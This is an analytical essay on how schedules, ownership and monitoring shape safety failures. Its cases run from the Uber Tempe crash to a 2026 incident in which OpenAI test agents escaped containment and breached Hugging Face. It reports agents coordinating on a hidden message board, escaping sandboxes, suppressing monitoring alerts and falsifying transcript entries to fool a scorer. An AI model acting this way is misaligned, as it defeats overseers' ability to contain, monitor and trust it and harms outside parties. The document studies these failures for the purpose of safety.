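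With 1.2 seconds left, the software calculated that a collision was imminent. But Uber had programmed it to wait one second if avoiding a crash required braking harder than 0.71 g (about seven-tenths of the acceleration due to gravity), in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash after that second, the software would not apply it in full just to make the impact less severe. Police tests showed that the car could have braked harder on that road, at about 0.92 g.

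Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking while Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars might have interfered with each other. Volvo's simulations suggest that these features might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

The system waited one second because experimental software detects many hazards that aren't there, and braking violently for each of them is also dangerous. The NTSB accepted that a short delay could be technically reasonable. But the design relied on the operator to do the emergency braking, with about a second left before impact.

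Uber put two people in each car until the autumn of 2017. One sat at the wheel and watched the road, while the other used a laptop to follow the car's path and record anything unusual. Uber then installed a tablet that made the recording simpler, and gave both jobs to the driver. The NTSB concluded that this gave the driver more to do, since using the tablet meant looking away from the road. The change also removed someone who might have spotted a hazard or reminded the driver to pay attention.

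A second person can greatly reduce the number of missed hazards. If two people each miss one hazard in 20, and their lapses are unrelated, both will miss only one in 400. The benefit at Uber was probably smaller, because the second operator spent much of the time looking at a laptop. But the second operator probably also kept the driver more attentive, since few people would watch a television show at the wheel with a colleague beside them.

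Each car had a camera facing the driver, so supervisors could check on operators who worked alone. They rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. These occasional checks caught 18 operators breaking the company's phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained the other nine. Uber had 254 operators in Tempe alone, so the 18 cases strongly suggested that routine checks would find more.

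Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed the recordings of the operator in the crash. In the records her managers looked at, she appeared to be a good operator, with no disciplinary record and an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. But she had also driven the same route 73 times with the software in control, and researchers who study complacency warn about this kind of experience.

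The Advanced Technologies Group employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, was responsible both for keeping the cars running and for judging whether they were safe to run. The NTSB described Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators and its failure to guard against complacency as "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as a contributing factor, along with the woman's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs.

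"Safety culture" can be a circular explanation if the only evidence of a bad culture is the accident it is supposed to explain. The NTSB had some separate evidence. Uber's own policy required drug tests before hiring, at random and after a crash, but the company did not test this operator before or after the crash. Investigators found no sign that drugs had affected her driving, so this lapse did not cause the accident, but it does show that Uber neglected its safety rules in other areas too.

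### How far a schedule explains the crash

The NTSB did not name a deadline as a cause. The closest link to deadline pressure is that Uber said removing the second operator allowed it to run more test vehicles. With one operator per car instead of two, the same staff can cover twice as many hours of driving. That is production pressure in a broad sense, since the Tempe centre's output was test driving. But wanting more test data is different from having to meet a launch date, and a company with no date in mind might have made the same choice to save money.

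Operator training also showed a smaller sign of time pressure. Most operators spent their first week of training in Pittsburgh, where the group had its headquarters, but "timing constraints" meant that some spent it at their home base. The operator in the crash was one of these, and trained in Tempe. This probably made no difference, because the NTSB ruled out a lack of experience or knowledge of the system as a factor.

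A later date would probably have helped with the software. After the crash, Uber ended the radar interference by changing the frequency of its own radars, which allowed it to leave Volvo's braking system on. It also removed the one-second wait. In a simulation of the crash, a September 2018 version of the software began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided the woman. However, Uber wrote that version knowing what had gone wrong, and a team with six extra months but no crash might have worked on something else. Uber also cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph, and removing the wait caused no increase in false alarms at that lower speed.

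More time would have done little to improve supervision. The managers already had the cameras and recordings and knew of 18 violations, and reviewing a sample of the recordings every week would not have delayed the programme much. This part of the failure looks more like neglect than haste. Removing the second operator falls somewhere in between, because Uber knowingly gave up a safeguard to get more driving out of the same number of people.

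### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had noticed signs of trouble about six weeks earlier.

In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents that should have been working separately left notes for each other. The team also saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that weaknesses in how the company escalated such early signs contributed to what followed.

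On June 27, a security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation and found that the agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that staff "determined" this, which sounds like a decision. OpenAI wrote "advised", which leaves open who decided, or whether anyone consciously did.

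Late on July 4, heavy activity by the agents knocked out a software service they shared. When responders investigated the next day, they found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weakness they had identified. The cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7. Agents reached the internet again on July 8 and broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems between July 11 and July 13.

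OpenAI took another week to realise that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether its own data was affected. OpenAI discovered its agents' role on July 20, while investigating a new alert from July 19.

The shutdown on July 5 shows that staff could stop the agents' work and were willing to do so once a service had failed. The restart was the weaker point, because OpenAI had fixed a particular flaw but the agents were still inclined to look for others. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or did not grasp its significance, although the team in May and the responders in June had both seen it. Vaughan described the same structural secrecy at NASA, where the gap between sighting and decision was months rather than weeks.

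Rebuilding the service also happened to erase the message board, which was the most visible sign of the problem. That may have made the problem look more thoroughly solved than it was. The agents soon set up a new board.

After the restart, events moved too fast for anyone to follow by watching individual agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 of them were using the new board. About 1,200 eventually did, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI launched further groups of agents on July 10 and July 11. Someone could have asked at each launch whether to continue, but the published accounts do not describe anyone doing so.

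### Pace, ownership or misjudgement

The evidence that OpenAI failed to stop the tests because it was in a hurry is weaker than it looks. The model behind most of the attack was an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so halting its tests would not have delayed its launch. OpenAI does not blame a deadline in its technical report. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was a public product, played a smaller part. OpenAI also says it uses such evaluations to decide what safeguards a model needs before release, so the testing was not entirely separate from the company's launches. But there is no evidence that anyone was waiting for these particular results.

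Pressure to do research quickly is a more plausible explanation than pressure to deploy. OpenAI restarted the evaluations two days after discovering that agents had taken control of an internal service, which seems fast, though it may be a normal time for a repair of this kind. When the company later paused some of its training, it reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research", so its staff had reasons to avoid stopping work. Stopping a single evaluation on June 27 would presumably have caused far less expense and delay, but the company has not said how much the on-call staff expected.

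OpenAI's own explanation points more towards unclear ownership. The company says that the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents. One of its reforms is to specify who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, which suggests that this was not clear to everyone before.

The staff may also have misjudged how serious the signs were. OpenAI had asked the agents to find and exploit software weaknesses, so an alert about behaviour that resembled hacking could have looked like the test working as planned. OpenAI says people did not yet understand what the message board and internet access meant for its ability to contain the agents. This explanation is believable, but a company has an interest in describing a bad decision as a failure of understanding.

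These explanations are compatible. When the severity is uncertain and nobody is clearly responsible for the decision, whatever is already happening tends to continue, as the evaluation did on June 27. The advice that stopping "was not required" suggests that anyone who wanted to stop had to justify it, but this is weak evidence because the phrase comes from a report written two months later.

OpenAI's two accounts, published on the same day, also differ slightly on whether the company should have responded sooner. The technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while the summary on OpenAI's website says they "should have".

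What staff saw and decided before the break-in is known almost entirely from OpenAI, and outsiders have not been able to check it. Wijk and Cotra, who work at METR, and Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment and their findings about the agents are valuable, but OpenAI set the dates they could examine, from June 26 to July 13, which excluded the sighting in May. The alert of June 27 fell within those dates, but almost all the data they reviewed was from July 7 or later. They had also agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, all about the models, their instructions and behaviour, and the test. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies were out of scope. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and did not try to confirm its claims.

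California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is more certain about the cause. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit against OpenAI in November 2026, blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". It alleges that the company "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. That wording leaves open the important question of whether staff understood the danger and carried on or did not see it. Accounts of Challenger are divided over the same choice between calculation and drift.

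According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If most of those episodes ended harmlessly, the normalization of deviance could help explain why staff were not more alarmed in June. The episodes would also make it harder for OpenAI to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack.

These claims remain allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The case could eventually provide better evidence than either side has published if it reveals what the on-call staff wrote to each other on June 27 and what they believed would happen if they stopped the run.

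### Reviewing code that AI has written

A programmer has to understand a software change well enough to write it, and a colleague often reads it before it becomes part of the product. When AI writes the code, the first of these intervention points largely disappears, and the reviewer may be the only person who looks at it.

Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's report on its October securities filing. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line.

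Suppose a colleague needed ten minutes to read one engineer's daily output in 2024. At the same reading speed, 45 times as much code would take seven and a half hours, about a full working day. Few companies could afford a full-time reader for every engineer, so reviewers have to read faster, skip some of the code or have software read it.

Any of these can be reasonable. Code volume is a crude measure of how much there is to check. AI may write ten lines where a person would have written three, and much of the code may be tests or experiments that never reach a customer. A mistake in an internal chart also matters less than one in the software that isolates an AI agent from the internet. Anthropic's figures show how much more code there is to review but don't measure how closely anyone reviews it.

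In the investigation at OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts to study, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). They gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages. The investigators checked samples by hand but "had to defer to these agents to a substantial extent in practice". The agents made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and the investigators expected that others remained.

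These investigators were AI safety specialists who were looking for deception and knew that the model doing the analysis had taken part in the attack. An engineer checking routine changes before a release has less reason to be suspicious and probably less time for each one. Still, Wijk and colleagues judged that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time without AI. They realistically had to choose between imperfect checking and a much smaller investigation, and a software team may face the same choice.

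Code is easier to check than an analysis of transcripts in that a reviewer can run it. Automated tests can show within minutes that a change has broken something. But tests find only the problems that someone thought to test for, and if the same model wrote both the code and the tests, the tests may leave out the same cases as the code. Developers may also leave security out of their instructions at first, as most developers in *From Preventive to Reactive* did.

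Reviewers may instead rely on the AI's record of what it did, which takes less time to read than the code but can be wrong. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had falsified entries to show one command while they ran another. All the cases the researchers found were small and obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool an automated scorer, not a person. These entries could still have misled a reviewer who read only the transcript.

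Complacency is a further risk, although the evidence for it comes from other fields. In a hypothetical team where one change in 1,000 contains a serious flaw, a reviewer who reads 50 changes a day will see one about every 20 working days. After a month of finding nothing, the reviewer might well read less carefully, much as the Uber operator stopped watching a road where nothing usually went wrong. The comparison is limited because a code reviewer can pause and go back, while a driver must notice the hazard within seconds, and because most research on complacency concerns continuous watching.

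A second AI model could do much of the reading and pass only the doubtful changes to a person. OpenAI's experiments give some reason for optimism. When the company later ran Codex's automatic reviewer on a set of transcripts from the Hugging Face incident, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. It had not been running during the evaluations, however, and flagging an obviously dangerous action is easier than noticing a subtle flaw in code that looks ordinary.

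Deployment pressure could weaken code review without leaving much trace. When Uber removed its second operator, the empty seat was visible. But if a reviewer spends two minutes on a change instead of the usual 20, the change still has the reviewer's name on it and the release still goes out on time. A company could plant known faults in the code and count how many its reviewers miss. If it did this both in quiet weeks and just before launches, it could also measure how much deadlines affect that number.

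## Why monitoring that exposes failures is built late

Logs, alerts and other failure monitoring give a team its next chance to catch faults that testers and reviewers missed before release. A team can launch a product without most of this monitoring. Customers can't tell whether anyone is checking the model's answers, though they would notice a missing button at once.

### What it takes to notice a failure

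Suppose an airline cuts the time limit for refund claims from 60 days to 30, but nobody updates the document that its AI chatbot relies on. The chatbot keeps telling customers they have 60 days. The website is running, and the replies are quick and polite. This is a silent failure, in which a model is wrong and nothing reports an error.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) explains that an AI system can stay online and return technically valid responses while its accuracy, fairness or safety gets worse. Its behaviour depends on what it learned in training and on the data it now receives, as well as on its code. Conventional software monitoring tracks things like speed, crashes and error rates, so it would show nothing unusual in such a case.

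To catch the refund error, the airline first needs a log of questions and answers so that someone can check what the chatbot told people. It also needs a measure of correct behaviour, such as an employee who compares 200 answers a day with the current refund policy. Then it needs a threshold, because one wrong answer in 200 might be a fluke, but five probably mean that something has changed. Crossing the threshold should send an alert to an owner, a named person who has to investigate. The owner needs a route to a fix, which here means permission to correct the document or switch the chatbot off. If any of these is missing, customers keep getting the wrong date.

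Correct behaviour is often the hardest thing to measure. Naveed and colleagues note that the true answers may arrive late or never, and that a company's response to a prediction can prevent it from learning them. For example, a bank that rejects applicants because a model predicts they will default never learns which of them would have repaid. Teams therefore rely on indirect signs, such as whether the incoming data has changed, or on a second AI model that grades the answers. Neither would necessarily help the airline, because its customers are asking the same questions as before and a grading model that reads the outdated document would mark the answers correct.

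Some of this work has to come late. A team can't know how many odd answers are normal until people use the product, so any threshold it sets before launch is partly a guess. But before the first user arrives, the team can build the log, name the owner and agree on who may switch the model off.

### What practitioners report

Abdelkader and colleagues asked 30 respondents to pick their five main problems with models in use. Silent failure was the most common choice, picked by 19. When asked how they found out that a model was not working properly, 19 respondents named user feedback, 16 named monitoring tools and seven named system crashes.

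Users are bad at detecting silent failures. A customer who hears "60 days" from the airline's chatbot has no reason to complain until the airline rejects a claim on day 45, and may then blame the airline's staff. However, the survey is small. Only 33 of the 85 people who agreed to take part finished it, and they may have cared more about reliability than those who gave up.

Developers who build on other companies' models seem to put more effort into testing than into monitoring. For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed such developers, then surveyed 86 more and compared their concerns with 874 reported AI incidents. Of the 16 developers whose interviews they analysed, 14 described testing models for failures, but only seven described tracking the model's inputs and outputs. Nine collected feedback from users. Collecting feedback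 was the least frequent of the practices the survey asked about, and about 13% of respondents never did it. Gao and colleagues suggest that many developers don't regard it as part of a software engineer's job. Even some open-source developers who ran entire projects said they released their software "as is" and rarely returned to the feedback.

In the same survey, 85% of respondents agreed that a lack of monitoring systems was a challenge. That figure is less striking than it looks, because respondents agreed with most of the difficulties the researchers asked about, and only two interviewees had raised this one.

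More practitioners say they monitor their systems than these results might suggest. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 people in 11 countries, and 77% said they monitored machine learning systems in use. This includes 19% who did it by hand and 9% who relied on users' feedback. The paper also cites an earlier survey of 188 practitioners, by Zimelewicz and colleagues, which found that most models in use had no monitoring. These results can both be true because the 77% is a share of people, while the earlier finding is about the share of models. For example, an engineer who monitors one of five models would count as monitoring in the first survey but add four unmonitored models to the second.

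The 2025 survey also asked whether people had run into problems with their systems in use. About three-quarters of those who monitored their systems had, compared with about half of those who did not. People may start monitoring after a bad experience, or people who don't monitor may have problems they don't know about. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, but the second is what we would expect if systems fail silently. As with the hospital units' error reports, fewer reported problems don't necessarily mean safer systems.

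About 40% of respondents said they took at least three days, and sometimes more than a week, to identify and resolve a problem. These estimates cannot include failures that nobody has found yet.

### Ownership and the work of setting up

In the 2025 survey, only about a third of participants answered an open question about the difficulties of monitoring. The largest group of answers, 40%, was about the extra work and cost, including false alarms and the effort of learning new tools. Another 31% were about setting up the monitors, which involves choosing what to measure and where to put the thresholds. One respondent described a tool that "required significant time to implement new monitoring requirements".

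The broader 2026 review draws on 94 sources, 37 of them academic and 57 "gray literature", such as preprints and the websites of companies that sell monitoring tools. The most frequently mentioned difficulty, in 31 sources, was tracing a failure to its cause when data, models and ordinary software all affect each other. Gaps in organisation and skills came next, in 30 sources. These include unclear responsibilities and knowledge scattered between teams, so that nobody is accountable for the monitoring as a whole. Fifteen sources mentioned poor alerts or badly chosen thresholds.

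Only ten sources proposed ways to close the organisational gaps, mainly simpler dashboards, better documentation and frameworks for organising the work. These make monitoring easier to understand, but a team still has to decide who responds to alerts at night. The review also found that software now does most of the detecting and alerting, while people still do much of the work of setting up monitors and investigating what they find. Automation therefore saves the least effort before launch, when a team is likely to be busiest.

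These counts show how many sources mention a difficulty, not how many teams have it. Companies that sell monitoring tools also have a reason to describe the problems their products solve. Of the 78 sources that presented a tool or method, 45 gave no formal evaluation and only nine tested it on a live system. This lack of evidence may itself delay monitoring, because an engineer who asks for three weeks to install a monitor will struggle to show a manager how many failures it is likely to catch.

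In earlier interviews by Shankar and colleagues, summarised in the 2025 survey, 18 machine learning engineers described running models as repetitive, manual work. Their main difficulties included investigating alerts and debugging rare errors. Monitoring and response came last in their workflow. If earlier steps overrun and the release date stays fixed, the last step loses time, although it is unclear from the summary whether this happened to these engineers.

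### Whether anyone has measured schedule pressure

These studies found weak monitoring, which deadlines might help explain, but none of them measured schedule pressure separately. Abdelkader and colleagues do not list a lack of time among the problems they found. The paper on the 91 practitioners describes questions about failures, methods, difficulties and priorities, but none about release dates. Schedule pressure is also not among the 19 kinds of difficulty identified in the review.

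A survey by Gao and colleagues comes closest to showing that time pressure delays monitoring. In it, 74% agreed that a lack of money and time made it hard to deal with AI failures. But the question combined money and time, and it covered all work on failures, not just monitoring. The developer they quote on the subject works for a small company and talks about its budget, not a deadline. Money and time also had the second-lowest average score of the 11 difficulties, below a shortage of staff, poor documentation and the lack of monitoring systems.

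Schedule pressure could still explain some of the other categories. "Extra workload" may mean that people had no time for monitoring because they were preparing a launch. An extra month before release would probably help a team that needs to connect a monitoring tool to its software, since that mostly takes engineers' time. It would do little for a team in which nobody is responsible for the alerts, because a manager could assign someone in an afternoon. The extra month might help a team define correct behaviour for a refund chatbot, which can be checked against a written policy, but perhaps not for a chatbot that gives advice on grief.

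This evidence supports unclear ownership and the burden of setting up monitors more strongly than deadlines as reasons for weak monitoring. Researchers could test the role of deadlines fairly easily, because companies' software records show when each monitor went into service. A study could compare those dates with launch dates on projects with tight and loose schedules.

### When there are more alerts than people to check them

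A team can have logs, thresholds and alerts on launch day and still miss nearly every failure. For example, an AI assistant might have a million sessions a day, 100 of which contain a serious failure. Its monitor might detect 90% of those failures and raise a false alarm on only 1% of the other sessions, but that 1% amounts to about 10,000 false alarms a day.

The monitor flags 90 failures, but it also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless sessions, or about 10,000. The team therefore receives roughly 10,090 alerts a day, and fewer than one in 100 is real. If each alert takes five minutes to check, the team would need about 105 people working eight-hour days to check them all. A team of five or six can check about 500. Unless it can tell which alerts are most likely to be real, it will find about four or five of the 90 failures.

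A more sensitive monitor would hardly help, as the following variations show.

| Failures detected | False alarm rate | Alerts per day | Real failures found in 500 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | about 10,090 | 4 or 5 |
| 100% | 1% | about 10,100 | 5 |
| 90% | 0.1% | about 1,090 | 41 |
| 60% | 0.1% | about 1,060 | 28 |

The team finds about six times as many failures with the monitor that misses 40% of them as it does with the original, because it wastes less time. Naveed and colleagues similarly warn in their review that adding monitors, or making them more sensitive, often creates more investigation work without improving the response.

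The example assumes that people check the 500th alert as carefully as the first. They probably won't if 99 out of 100 alerts are false, and the review describes engineers becoming desensitised to alerts. The Uber operator in Tempe had a similar problem staying attentive to a road where almost nothing happened.

The example is too pessimistic if the flagged failures share a cause. If all 90 come from one outdated document, for instance, an attentive reader may see the pattern after examining four or five, and one correction fixes them all. If they have 90 different causes, about 85 will go unexamined. Software that groups similar alerts would therefore help a small team a great deal, but the review lists merging duplicate alerts among the problems that still need work.

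Deployment pressure could make alert overload worse in two ways, though the studies did not test this. First, to reduce false alarms, a team has to examine past alerts, record which were real and adjust the thresholds. That takes weeks after the launch, when the engineers may already be working on the next one. Second, a new version of the model can make the old thresholds wrong. Naveed and colleagues recommend reviewing thresholds after every update, so a team that updates its model monthly would have to repeat the work each month.

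### What turns up when someone looks at the logs

AI companies increasingly need to monitor agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. In May 2026, METR published its Frontier Risk Report, which assesses the risks from agents that companies use internally. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to a lot of unpublished information.

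For the report, METR collected 44 incidents in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 18 from METR's own tests of the models, 24 from public documents, and two that companies shared anonymously. In 25 of the incidents, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone about it. In five, it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection.

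No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs in any of the 44 cases. METR concluded that routine monitoring could catch all of them "if applied". This suggests that companies could have caught a good deal of misbehaviour with methods they already had.

But the conclusion is partly circular, because a catalogue includes only incidents that somebody noticed. An incident in which an agent erased its traces would be missing. METR acknowledges that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report. The finding also looks less secure than it did in the spring, because OpenAI disclosed in October that internal agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts.

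The catalogue also can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave. METR judged more than 100 solutions in its own tests to be cheating, but included only the most interesting ones. Of the 24 public incidents, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post, a difference that may only reflect how much each company publishes.

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that by September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that an outside evaluator would consider problematic. Her unnamed sources said these included escapes from isolated test environments and attempts to get around monitors. Some attempts failed, and most of the incidents were not known to have caused harm outside the companies. Some incidents came from tests meant to make models misbehave.

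It is hard to tell whether this is a lot without knowing how many runs the companies examined. Mills's sources said that companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs, or more. Twenty thousand incidents would be 4% of 500,000 runs but 0.4% of five million. Anthropic published a rate for one model, Claude Opus 5.5, which tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs. In those experiments the model could not complete the task any other way, so the rate is a poor guide to its behavior in ordinary use.

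Whatever the rate, somebody has to read the records. Reviewing 20,000 incidents at half an hour each would take 10,000 hours, or about five people working for a year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company's review had been slower than it would have liked. The companies evidently kept enough records to investigate these incidents afterwards, but Mills does not say how many set off an alert at the time. That number would show whether the companies lacked monitors or lacked people to respond to them.

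### Models that run before anyone monitors them

Companies often plan their monitoring around a model's public release, but their staff and testers use the model earlier. At a briefing in September 2026, Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said that models inside the companies had not necessarily gone through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Gioino reports that Chan called this a potential factor in some recent incidents but did not name one.

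The companies' own statements are better evidence. OpenAI said it intentionally left its safeguards off during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic said its Claude models were running without the safety monitoring and filters used on public versions when they broke into three companies' systems during tests.

There is a good reason to switch off some safeguards in a test. If a filter blocks every dangerous request, testers learn how well the filter works but not what the model could do without it. This reason does not apply to a monitor that only records what the model does, because it leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so switching it off needs a separate justification, such as cost. The admissions concern cybersecurity tests, so they are not evidence that companies leave ordinary internal use unmonitored. They do show that monitoring planned for launch day can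 come too late, because a model can do harm before then.

This gap may exist because staff thought of monitoring as protection for customers, and an internal test had no customers. A release date is a less likely explanation, because a company that already runs a monitor on its public models would probably need little time to extend it to a test.

### The case for learning from release

Many people in AI would say that some failures will inevitably be found late, because only real use can reveal them. This is the main argument for iterative deployment, in which a company releases a system, watches what happens and strengthens safeguards as problems appear.

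Testing before release can easily miss rare failures. Suppose a model fails dangerously once in 100,000 sessions. A test of 3,000 representative prompts has about a 3% chance of triggering that failure, but with a million sessions a day, it will happen about ten times a day. Users also do things that testers would not think of, and the world changes after the test, as it did for the airline's chatbot. According to both the 2025 survey and the 2026 review, testing before release cannot ensure a system's reliability. A company that waited until it had found every failure would never release anything, and would learn less than a rival that released carefully.

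David Robinson, a former OpenAI safety employee who helped draft the company's framework for managing severe risks, rejected this approach in an October 2026 essay in *The Atlantic*. According to The Express Tribune, he wrote that OpenAI relies heavily on iterative deployment and that "the time for trial and error is over". He wanted safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation, with more safety research before companies develop more capable systems. OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage.

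The two sides disagree partly because they have different kinds of failure in mind. The sycophantic GPT-4o supports the case for iterative deployment fairly well, since OpenAI could spot and reverse the fault within days. Robinson's objection is strongest for a failure that does irreversible harm the first time, because even a perfect monitor would detect it too late to prevent the harm. His comparison with aviation is less clear-cut, because airlines have also learned a great deal from accidents, though they had flight recorders on board and investigators who did not work for the airline.

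Iterative deployment therefore depends on having monitoring in place before release. In the example of ten dangerous failures a day, a team that detects the problem immediately and takes two days to fix it exposes about 20 people. A team that adds monitoring a month after launch exposes about 300 before it can start counting the failures. If the failures are silent, the second team may take the lack of visible problems that month as evidence that the release was safe, and use it to justify a faster schedule for the next one.

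Explaining a failure also takes longer than noticing it. METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The investigators would ask what caused the agent's behaviour, whether particular training had encouraged it, and whether the planned fix would remove the cause. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. A company that releases a new model every few weeks could have two or three more in use before it knows why the first one failed.

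## Changing reporting: channels, legal protection and documentation

Logs can show that a model failed, but somebody usually has to tell decision-makers that a tester had doubts beforehand or that a reviewer ran out of time. Companies and governments have tried to encourage such reports with reporting channels, legal protection and compulsory documents, and some of their methods come from aviation.

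### Near-miss reports in aviation

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The FAA set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead. In its Aviation Safety Reporting System, a pilot, mechanic or air traffic controller describes what went wrong, and analysts remove the names before sharing the account. To encourage reporting, the FAA usually waives the fine or suspension for an accidental violation if the person files within ten days and the violation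 did not involve a crime or an accident.

People have filed more than two million reports with NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which shows that they use it but not that it prevents accidents. NASA cautions that voluntary reports can't show how often a hazard occurs. Airline flying has become much safer since the system began in 1976, but aircraft, training and collision-warning equipment have improved too, so it is hard to say how much the reports contributed.

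An AI company could copy aviation's separation between those who receive reports and those who punish. The incentive to report would be harder to copy, because AI engineers have no licences to lose. They worry about how employers and colleagues will react, and a regulator can't protect them from a bad performance review. The aviation system also takes reports after the event, such as a pilot's account of a near miss, so it is a poor fit for a tester who has doubts about a launch and needs an answer before it happens.

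### Blameless reviews of software failures

After a serious outage, many software companies hold a blameless review. The team assumes that everyone acted reasonably given what they knew, then writes a timeline, works out what contributed to the failure and assigns repairs. If an engineer deleted the wrong database, the team asks why a single command could delete it, not why the engineer was careless. Engineers at Etsy and Google helped popularise the practice in the 2010s.

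Support for this practice comes mainly from engineers' own accounts, not from comparisons of failure rates with and without it. Counting reviews would not show whether it works because, as with Edmondson's hospital units, a more open team may record more of its failures. Better measures would be how many of the agreed repairs a team completes and how often the same failure returns.

Deadlines threaten those repairs most, because a team can write the review in a day or two, but the repairs may take weeks of work from engineers whom managers want on the next launch.

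A review that avoids blame can also omit causes. In its account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI referred to the decision-makers as "we", which protected individuals but also hid who approved the launch and what pressures they faced. A review can omit people's names and still record their roles.

### What AI companies promise staff who speak up

Internal channels let staff report a safety concern to someone other than their manager, often anonymously, and companies with anti-retaliation policies promise not to punish them for it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored such promises in the published safety frameworks of 12 companies.

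Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored highest at 90%. Anthropic promised that staff could anonymously tell its Responsible Scaling Officer about breaches of its safety policy, and that complaints about the officer could go to the board. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of a company, to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. Microsoft and xAI scored 75%. OpenAI scored 25% because its framework mentioned a whistleblower policy but did not promise to protect people from retaliation. Almost all the others scored 10% or less.

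The scores measure what companies wrote in one document. They don't show whether a company protects its staff under another policy, whether it keeps its promises, how many concerns staff raised, or what managers did about those concerns.

Protecting people who report breaches of a framework achieves little if the framework has few requirements. On paper, xAI's staff had a well-protected way to report breaches, and the company scored 75% for speaking up. But its framework committed it to very little, and it scored only 5% for "risk treatment", which covers safeguards and monitoring.

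Anonymity may also fail when reporters need it most. If only three people have seen a bad test result in the week before a launch, their manager can probably guess who reported it.

### What the law requires

California turned some of these promises into legal duties in January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, OpenAI and xAI were the only developers publicly known to meet the computing threshold as of January 2026, and only OpenAI also met the revenue threshold.

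The whistleblower section, which FindLaw reproduces, bans retaliation against "covered employees" who report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report to a manager, the state's attorney general or a federal authority. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send whoever used it a monthly update, and share reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter. The monthly updates address the belief that nobody will act, which is a common reason for not reporting.

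The law also shifts the burden of proof to the company once an employee shows that speaking up probably contributed to a dismissal. The company must then provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This makes it easier to defend an engineer's job, but it doesn't change who has to prove whether the model is safe.

The Institute for Law & AI identifies several gaps:

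- Covered employees are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", and courts may have to decide who that includes. Other employees have protection only when they report a violation of the law.
- Contractors, who often test models for AI companies, have no protection under the law.
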